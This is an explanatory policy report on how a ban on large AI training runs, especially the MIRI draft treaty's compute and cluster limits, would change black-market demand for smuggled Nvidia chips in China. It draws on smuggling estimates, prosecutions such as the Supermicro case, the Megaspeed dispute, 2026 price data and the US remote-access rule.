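# How outlawing large AI training would change black-market demand for AI chips

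## What would a training ban outlaw that export controls do not?

AI chips are processors built for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, including the H100 and B300. The United States restricts their sale to China and several other countries, but smugglers bring some in anyway. The restriction is an export control, which governs sending a good abroad but not what a foreign buyer does with it at home. A Chinese company that obtains smuggled chips can install them in an ordinary data center, advertise for customers and run them day and night.

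A training ban would restrict the use of chips rather than their sale. It is a law or treaty that forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation, wherever the computer is. No country has adopted one, but detailed proposals exist. Under such a ban, smuggled chips would lose a large part of their lawful use, and a buyer who still wanted them for a big training run would have to hide them for as long as they ran. Many buyers would presumably give up. But trades with heavier penalties usually have higher prices, and high prices could attract organized crime or governments. It is not obvious which effect would be stronger.

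Training makes a model by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its output fits the data. Inference is running a finished model, as when ChatGPT answers a question. The same chips can do both. A single chip would take far too long to train a large model, so developers link hundreds or thousands of chips into a cluster that works on one job. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision.

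"Demand" here means the number of servers buyers would take at each price, which is different from the number they end up buying. Suppose that buyers in some country would take 1,000 smuggled servers a year at $300,000 each, and 800 at $400,000. If tougher policing of smugglers raises the price to $400,000, purchases fall to 800, but demand has not changed, and buyers will return if the price drops. If a new law makes the servers dangerous to run, buyers might take only 500 even at $300,000, which is a fall in demand. A fall in demand lowers both price and sales, whereas pressure on sellers lowers sales but raises the price. A training ban would probably both reduce demand and put pressure on sellers.

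### One smuggled server under export controls

Suppose a trading company in Southeast Asia buys a server with eight H100s, signs a statement that the server will stay there, and then ships it to Shenzhen without the license that US rules require. The trading company has broken US export law, and so has any American supplier who knew where the server was going. Anyone who hid it from Chinese customs may also have broken Chinese import rules, but that offence concerns duties and paperwork and would be the same for any other goods.

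From then on, the server is legal in China. The Shenzhen dealer who resells it commits no crime there, and neither does the company that buys it, keeps it, rents it out or trains a model on it. That company can sell the model on the same terms as any other Chinese AI firm. Beijing has at times discouraged or limited purchases of foreign chips, but for its own reasons. US regulations also forbid people abroad to resell or use goods they know were exported unlawfully. US prosecutors can charge such people, and US officials can put their companies on a trade blacklist. This is inconvenient and sometimes expensive for a buyer who stays in China, but it gives him no reason to hide the machine from the local police, the power company or his own customers.

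### The limits in the MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal for a training ban comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the team's draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The team published it in November 2025 and amended it in 2026. Its members concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist and describe their numbers as best guesses.

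Training above the main limit of 10^24 FLOP is illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, open the code and data to review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty, because many of them are free to download and nobody can recall them. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

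Scher and colleagues would have preferred to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the computation used in training instead. They set the limit low enough that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

A second set of rules concerns the chips themselves. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (what 16 H100s hold), must be housed in a registered facility, a data center declared to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit by accident. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if links of more than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work on a job together over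 any network. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, had no memory limit. The MIRI team added one to make it harder to spread an illegal training run over many small sites. Under that limit, even a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s would have to be in a registered facility, because the eight chips hold about 2,300 gigabytes.

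The number 16 is based on how long training would take. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate at 8-bit precision and reach half of their maximum speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the main training limit of 10^24. Reaching that limit in thirty days would take about 390 H100s on the same assumptions. Those chips would cost roughly $12 million at the 2025 price, and the owner would have to register a cluster of that size.

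The chip limit matches the training limit less closely for models that already exist. Sixteen H100s would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training in about 73 days. An owner who continued past that point would break the law, but would not have enough chips to raise suspicion. Better algorithms could create further gaps, since the computation needed to train a model of given ability has been falling about threefold each year. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, and the technical body could propose a lower chip limit, such as 8 H100-equivalents.

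### The same server under a training ban

A treaty of this kind binds governments, so each member would have to pass its own laws against forbidden training and unregistered clusters, as the United States did in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Those national laws would apply to private offenders. The table assumes that China has joined the treaty and passed such laws. The middle column shows a simpler ban that forbids large training runs but does not restrict who can own chips.

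| Step | US export controls only | Ban on large training only | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export to China | Exporter breaks US law | Exporter breaks US law, if export controls remain | Exporter breaks national law if the shipment bypasses the treaty's tracking system |
| Resale in China | No crime in China | No crime in China | Dealer breaks Chinese law if the sale bypasses tracking |
| Possession | No crime in China | No crime in China | Owner breaks Chinese law if the server is part of an unregistered cluster above the chip limit |
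| Operation (inference) | No crime in China | No crime in China | Lawful for existing models, but not on an unregistered cluster above the chip limit |
| Training | No crime in China | Developer breaks Chinese law above the training limit | Developer breaks Chinese law above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^22 without approval |
| Sale of the trained model | No crime in China | Depends on the wording of the ban | No clause aimed at the sale itself |

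Under the MIRI draft, exporting AI chips to China can be lawful. Members may sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval, provided that the technical body tracks the shipment. Selling to a Chinese buyer would no longer be an offence in itself, but avoiding the tracking would be.

The legal status of the server also depends on how many others are in the same building. One server with eight H100s is under the limit, and so are two, but a third brings the total to 24 H100s and creates a cluster that must be registered. The owner could not avoid this by moving machines between sites, because the draft prohibits rotating small stocks to defeat monitoring.

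Selling an illegally trained model is the step the draft covers least clearly. The articles on training and chips have no separate clause for it, but the draft's definitions treat unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Article I forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence, so a national legislature would have grounds to punish the seller. Selling the model would also be difficult in practice. Registered facilities may run older models and other approved work, but customers who wanted to run a new, unexplained model there on a large scale would have to account for it to inspectors.

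### Why an illicit cluster would have to hide

Whether a ban covers possession matters a lot to a smuggler's customer. Under a ban on training alone, the owner of 390 unregistered H100s does not violate it until a training run passes the limit. He can rent the cluster out openly for inference and train a forbidden model at night. The police would have to prove what the chips had computed, and training and inference look much alike from outside the building. The owner needs to hide only the training run, and a buyer who only wants inference has nothing to hide.

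A bill before the US Congress is closer to this type. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would punish people who develop, possess, fund or deploy a superintelligent system or one with listed "precursor" traits, even if they acted recklessly and without intent, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). It would also punish those who break a pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a threshold that Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, took from the bill's official summary. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, give the penalties as up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti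 (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. Reason describes a ban on possessing certain AI systems, not on possessing unregistered chips.

The MIRI draft would prohibit keeping a cluster above the chip limit outside a registered facility. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and move them into registered facilities, and would update a list of chip locations, quantities and serial numbers at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues chose this heavy-handed method because today's chips can't be monitored securely from a distance, so inspectors have to know where they are.

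Registering the 390 H100s would defeat their owner's purpose, because inspectors would monitor what the chips were doing. If the owner left the cluster unregistered but visible, inspectors would visit, and they would not need to establish what it had been computing, because having an unregistered cluster that large would itself be a violation. The owner would therefore have to hide the building's purpose, power supply and staff from the day the chips arrived, even on days when they ran only harmless inference.

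Lawful inference would continue in the registered facilities, and Scher and colleagues want people to keep access to existing versions of services such as ChatGPT. They wrote in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, but that a model able to automate a substantial part of AI development would warrant controls on inference too. The first judgment looks weaker now. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, mostly because of the use of AI in research and development. A ban drafted today might well restrict some inference, which would leave even fewer legal uses for a smuggled chip anywhere.

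The coalition's rules would apply only in member countries. An unregistered cluster in a non-member country would break no local law, so members would again rely on export controls on chips, backed by sanctions and, if necessary, direct disruption. A buyer there would be in roughly the same position as a Chinese buyer today, except that foreign governments would be looking for his cluster.

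## How does the chip black market work when buyers can run the chips openly?

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips into China by the end of 2025. It gives a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 percent of the world's. Nearly all the buyers could run the chips without breaking a law at home, and a training ban would change this market.

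### The size of the market

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One, its diversion estimate, starts outside China, where chips leave lawful trade. It adds up the cases that prosecutors and journalists described in 2024 and 2025, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that figure because some allegations may be false and some missing chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

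For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of dealers inside China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the probable number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. Both calculations are simulations, in which a computer picks a random value for every uncertain input, works out the total, and repeats this many times to get a range.

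The least certain input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's middle value is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text, though a note gives the upper end as 60 percent. Epoch AI had no direct measurement for chips, so it drew on estimates for other crimes, including 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because catching a repeat smuggler once can reveal earlier shipments.

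The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases actually reached China, the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent, and fewer than 190,000 at 80 percent.

The resale estimate does not depend on this detection rate and is similar in size, which is somewhat reassuring. But it relies on much of the same journalism, and averaging the two results narrows the combined range without adding any evidence.

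The main earlier estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its middle value is about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. CNAS modelled two routes. Shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and re-export them, while cloud companies order in bulk from server makers and pass on part of what they buy. Epoch AI's figure for 2024 is similar, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers in that year from CNAS.

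| Estimate | Period | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024 only | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
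| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about two thirds more chips in 2025 than in 2024, and three times as much computing power. Computing power grew more than the number of chips because roughly half of the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300.

### From a front company to a Chinese customer

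The best documented case involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and that they directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers in its own name. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025.

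Supermicro delivered the servers to Southeast Asia, often by way of Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Meanwhile, the defendants and the front company's executives wrote false records that named the front company as the final user. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million reached China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

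The front company did not have the data centers to run the servers it ordered. Erich Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that a Bangkok firm, OBON, received the servers. Grunewald points out that they would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

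When Supermicro's compliance staff came to check on the servers in August 2025, they saw thousands of non-working replicas in a rented warehouse. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto some of the same replicas. These efforts were meant to deceive the manufacturer and the US government, and prosecutors describe no similar effort to deceive anyone in China.

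The three men charged in the American case, Sun, Liaw and Chang, all worked on the selling side. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial has been moved to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up such exports. They reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026).

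Much of the trade is smaller and less elaborate. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and company records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or around $270,000 each on average, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. CNAS notes that most of the Chinese dealers interviewed by journalists said they used overseas shell companies and simple tricks such as relabelling boxes as tea or toys.

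The brokers in the Supermicro case already had customers, but other sellers advertise to find buyers. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2024 that found more than 70 dealers on online marketplaces. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. Many dealers had only a few dozen chips to sell, but one vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

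The biggest dealer in Epoch AI's evidence, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips between April and July 2025. The Financial Times put total black-market sales in the same period at more than $1 billion. During those months, the United States was also blocking the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to be legal to sell to China.

### The disputed case of Megaspeed

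Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion or more between 2023 and November 2025. It put many of them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US rules generally allow such rentals abroad as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Epoch AI leaves chips rented this way out of its total.

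Investigators want to know whether Megaspeed also sent chips to China. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could find only about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips, Grunewald reports. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company said that reviews by US officials, Malaysian officials and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers.

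The dispute over Megaspeed grew in November 2026. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off in 2025. *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (CNA, 2026).

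On November 23 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not say in the rule that any diversion took place. Days later, an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips was reported at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, says the rack was a licensed sample that went to Malaysia in late 2025. Nobody has confirmed how it got from there to Shanghai, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026).

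The outcome will affect the estimates because Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of cases. Nearly two fifths of that list may therefore be chips that never left Southeast Asia. Epoch AI allows for this by using a range of zero to 50,000 for the number of Megaspeed chips that reached China.

Other evidence suggests the total could be too low. Grunewald cites a report in The Information in which two acquaintances of a senior Megaspeed executive said she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. It is unclear how many of the chips were Megaspeed's. If the account is accurate, a single network moved about half as many chips as Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smugglers through 2025, although some of the shipments may have taken place after that.

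### What the chips cost

Chinese buyers paid about 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price in this period, according to Epoch AI. (Prices rose further in 2026.) Epoch AI lists three large deals for chips as fast as the H100: $120 million for 2,400 chips (roughly $50,000 per chip), $103 million for about 2,000 ($51,500), and $230 million for 4,800 ($48,000). The three sellers charged nearly the same price per chip, as one would expect if customers could compare offers.

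The markup varied more. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the maker's price, the seller of the 2,000 chips charged about twice that price, and the seller of the 4,800 charged about 1.3 times. At $50,000 a chip, a server with eight H100s cost a Chinese buyer about $400,000, compared with roughly $250,000 on the legal market in 2025.

CNAS calculates that smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million in combined profit. That is more than double what the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security spends each year on enforcing export controls. The markup also has to cover the sellers' costs, such as front companies, brokers, any bribes, and the risk of prison. It does not have to cover much risk to the buyer, who pays the same as anyone else for electricity and staff once the server is in his building.

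### Who buys them

Journalists and prosecutors have learned much more about sellers than about final customers, but the known customers vary. The 2,400 chips for $120 million were for a Chinese electrical appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia required an inspection to check that the equipment was properly in place.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald describes. The filings list the owner as a drone distributor, which bought the servers from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

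Data center operators have placed larger orders. Quartz reported that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts. It is not clear how many of the chips arrived. Cloud companies buy chips to rent to others, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found several clouds and marketplaces in China offering H100s.

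Universities and research institutes buy much smaller quantities. C4ADS searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that these institutions had acquired at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Most of them have ties to the government and the defense industry, so some of the chips may serve military research. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and believes the real number is almost certainly higher.

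Most of the larger known buyers appear to want chips to earn money from AI products or from renting out computing power. They pay the markup because Nvidia's chips are faster than the Chinese alternatives, more plentiful and easier to program. According to CNAS, only two of 22 notable models that Chinese organizations had developed on their own by 2025, and whose hardware is public, were trained on Chinese chips. The other 20 did not necessarily need smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold China almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the 2025 restriction, and Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad.

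### What open use gives a buyer

A Chinese buyer can shop openly for a smuggled server. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, many with photographs. Sellers who mentioned their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for whole servers and 400 for single cards. The listings implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warns that these figures are patchy and probably unreliable, and dealers may well have exaggerated or advertised the same chips twice. Even if the stock figures are wrong, a buyer could ask ten dealers for a quote in an afternoon.

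The buyer can then put the servers wherever electricity and land are cheap, including in someone else's commercial data center, and the data center's operator can know exactly what the machines are. If one breaks, an independent repair shop can fix it without committing a crime, which is especially useful for smuggled servers because they presumably come without the maker's support. The buyer can also hire engineers through a public advertisement that names the hardware, and those engineers can mention the job when they look for their next one.

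Open use also makes it easier to find customers. A cloud company can rent out smuggled chips by the hour, and competition was strong enough that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, the Financial Times reported in September 2024. A company that trains a model on smuggled chips can sell access to the model under its own name. If the Moonshot filings are accurate, the owner of smuggled servers can even lease them to a famous AI developer and describe the arrangement in documents for financiers. An owner can also sell servers he no longer needs, which makes buying them less risky.

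Buyers still have to think about the US trade blacklist. The universities in C4ADS's records bought their chips inside much larger contracts, through suppliers without the proper credentials. Well-known companies also have a reason to rent chips from obscure owners instead of buying them. But buyers are mainly being discreet towards Americans, who can't search a data center in China.

### Which of these advantages need legal use at home

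Smuggling methods hardly depend on whether the buyer can legally use the chips. Smugglers already break US law by using front companies, false records and unmarked boxes, and these methods would work in much the same way if Chinese law also punished the buyer. Nvidia's chips would also still be technically ahead of Chinese ones.

Everything the buyer does afterwards is more exposed, because public listings, commercial data centers, repair shops, job advertisements, leases and paying customers all involve outsiders. Under a ban, any of these outsiders could report an illicit cluster or face charges for helping to run it. An owner could still use nearly all of these channels under a ban on training alone, but under the MIRI draft he would lose most of them as soon as his cluster exceeded the chip limit.

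Buyers who find their chips through dealers would have the most trouble. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 percent of smuggled chips (range 57 to 96 percent) pass through dealers and brokers. Many of these sellers are visible because they need to attract customers, so police could start looking for them on the websites that journalists used. A large company or a government body that arranges its own imports doesn't need public listings, though it would still need a building, electricity and people to run the machines.

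## What happened when China and the United States also restricted buyers?

Most customers in the smuggling market could buy and run chips without interference at home. From 2025, the Chinese and US governments also put some pressure on buyers. Beijing told Chinese companies to stop ordering certain Nvidia chips, and in November 2026 Washington began to require licenses for chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers. These measures are the closest the chip market has come to a test of a training ban, although Chinese companies may still train whatever they like.

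### China's limits on Nvidia chips

China restricted buyers mostly by instructing particular companies rather than by publishing laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, labelled some US graphics processors a security risk and wanted to know whether they contained backdoors (hidden means of access), according to GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In November, Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those in early construction had to remove foreign ones.

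The instruction to state-funded data centers was the closest China came to restricting the use of chips, but it applied only to operators who had taken public money. It is unclear whether the authorities ever punished a private company for running Nvidia chips. If they did, it did not deter the dealers. GamersNexus met middlemen, users and repair shops in 2025 and concluded that only the United States considered the trade illegal. More than a year later, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that B300 servers were still for sale in China and that a Shenzhen vendor had volunteered that he also sold to Russians and Iranians. Dealers would be unlikely to talk to journalists this openly if the police were arresting their customers.

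Nvidia's lawful trade suffered much more. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security allowed sales of the H200, a chip one step above the H100, if, among other conditions, the Chinese buyer screened its own customers and an independent US laboratory tested the product. Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China by February 24, according to an American official quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Either government could have caused the delay. In September, Fadilpasic's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sent AI chips to China under tight controls, after months of restrictions and a market share near zero.

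Over the same months, the price of smuggled servers doubled despite the limits on buyers. Regulators can easily find out what Alibaba has ordered from Nvidia, but it is much harder for them to trace a server that a small company buys from a dealer and leases to someone else. The limits may also have sent some customers to the black market, since a company that could not legally get an H200 might buy a smuggled B300 instead. Others presumably switched to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, so total demand for Nvidia chips might have been even higher without Beijing's restrictions.

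### Black-market prices in 2026

In late 2025, a server with eight B300s cost about 4 million yuan in China. By the end of April 2026 it cost about 7 million yuan, or $1 million, according to four industry sources in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*. The US list price was around $550,000, according to The Next Web (2026).

Chinese chip traders told the Financial Times in June that the price of banned Nvidia AI servers had more than doubled in six months. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) and TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* repeat the traders' figures. The largest increase came after that. Downing (2026) reported a price of $2.8 million on November 9 in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and Ferreira (2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million later that month in *Export-banned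 Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

| Date | Price in China | Multiple of US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000) | About 1 | The Next Web |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 1.8 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2 | TechSpot |
| November 9, 2026 | $2.8 million | 5 | Downing |
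| November 26, 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 | Ferreira |

The multiples are rough. All but the last assume a US price of $550,000, but TechSpot puts it at around $400,000. That would raise the June multiple to almost 3 and the late-2025 multiple to about 1.4, close to the 1.5 to 2 that Epoch AI reported for smuggled chips in general through 2025. The November figures may also overstate what a typical buyer paid, because Ferreira's is the top of a range of offers and Downing's is for a "rack", which might be larger than a server. The markup was still clearly far larger in November 2026 than a year earlier.

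Rents roughly indicate what a server was worth to its users. In April, Chinese companies could rent one for up to 190,000 yuan a month, according to Particle News' *china b300 ai server prices hit 1 million after smuggling crackdown*. An owner who had paid 7 million yuan would need about 37 months at that rent to recover the purchase price, before paying for electricity or staff. At $3.4 million, it would take more than ten years, and the server would be obsolete by then. So by November, rents had risen several-fold, few buyers were paying the highest prices, or those who did expected to earn much more from using the chips than from renting them out.

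Renting also helped companies avoid US sanctions. The Standard's sources said that many Chinese technology companies did not want Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of them. The threat of sanctions therefore affected who owned the servers, but the same companies kept using them, and their demand helped keep the price rising.

### Reading demand from prices

These prices alone cannot show how much Chinese demand grew in 2026, because growing demand and shrinking supply both raise prices. Demand may have grown enormously. Particle News cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that in March Chinese models produced 32 percent of the world's tokens, the pieces of text that language models generate. But supply was also under pressure, as smugglers had more trouble getting servers into China after US prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder that month.

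The number of servers sold would help. Suppose that dealers sold 1,000 servers a month at 4 million yuan, and that the same buyers would have taken only 600 at 8 million. The price then doubles. What happened to demand depends on how many servers dealers now sell:

| Monthly sales at 8 million yuan | What happened to demand | What happened to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | Rose | Unclear |
| 800 | Rose | Fell |
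| 600 | Unchanged | Fell |
| 300 | Fell | Fell |

If price and sales both rise, demand must have grown, because otherwise buyers would have bought less at the higher price. If the price rises and sales fall, supply must have shrunk, but demand could have moved either way. Finding out which way it moved requires estimating how many servers the old buyers would have bought at the new price (the 600 in the example), and nobody has a good estimate for smuggled chips.

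The bottom row matters most for a training ban. Demand has halved, with buyers wanting 300 servers at a price where they would once have bought 600, but the price has doubled because supply fell even further. A journalist who checked prices in Shenzhen a year after a ban might well find them higher than ever and report that the ban had failed.

For 2026, the most useful data would be the number of servers that reached Chinese buyers each month and the prices they paid. The US price also needs tracking, because part of the increase could come from a worldwide shortage. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that demand far exceeded supply, according to Stan. A shortage that affected everyone equally would raise the price in China but not the multiple in the first table, which rose several times over.

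The best available figure for quantity is SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China in total, reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so they would raise the total in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's middle estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

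The difference suggests that many chips still got through in 2026, in which case the crackdown cannot explain the whole price increase. This evidence is weak because the two groups use different methods, SemiAnalysis may have counted chips that Nvidia sold lawfully before the United States restricted them, and its total is still within Epoch AI's range. Two totals produced by the same method, a year apart, would be stronger evidence.

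### The remote-access rule

The main lawful alternative to smuggled chips was renting chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August 2026 a US agency was trying to find out how much of this was happening. The government had already limited a related practice, Chinese companies buying chips for their own data centers abroad. The Commerce Department opened that route in May 2025 and said about a year later that it would enforce license requirements on such sales. An industry source quoted in The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* thought that hundreds of thousands of chips had been shipped in the meantime. Nvidia also acted on its own, and by early November it was holding its cloud partners to a 51 percent non-Chinese quota, according to Downing.

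The new rule took effect on November 19. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

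"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 times 16), so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The threshold applies to the combined total for all such customers of a data center, and an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips among linked sites.

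Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, a training run on 760 H100s would reach the draft's main training limit in about fifteen days. A Chinese developer could therefore, without a license, rent enough chips abroad to train a model that the draft would forbid.

The rule also covers chips already in place. A data center that was serving Chinese companies above the threshold has until February 17, 2027 to get a license, or it may "face future export restrictions". An owner who bought chips for permitted customers and later switches to Chinese ones can also need a license. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now require a license regardless of the customer, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

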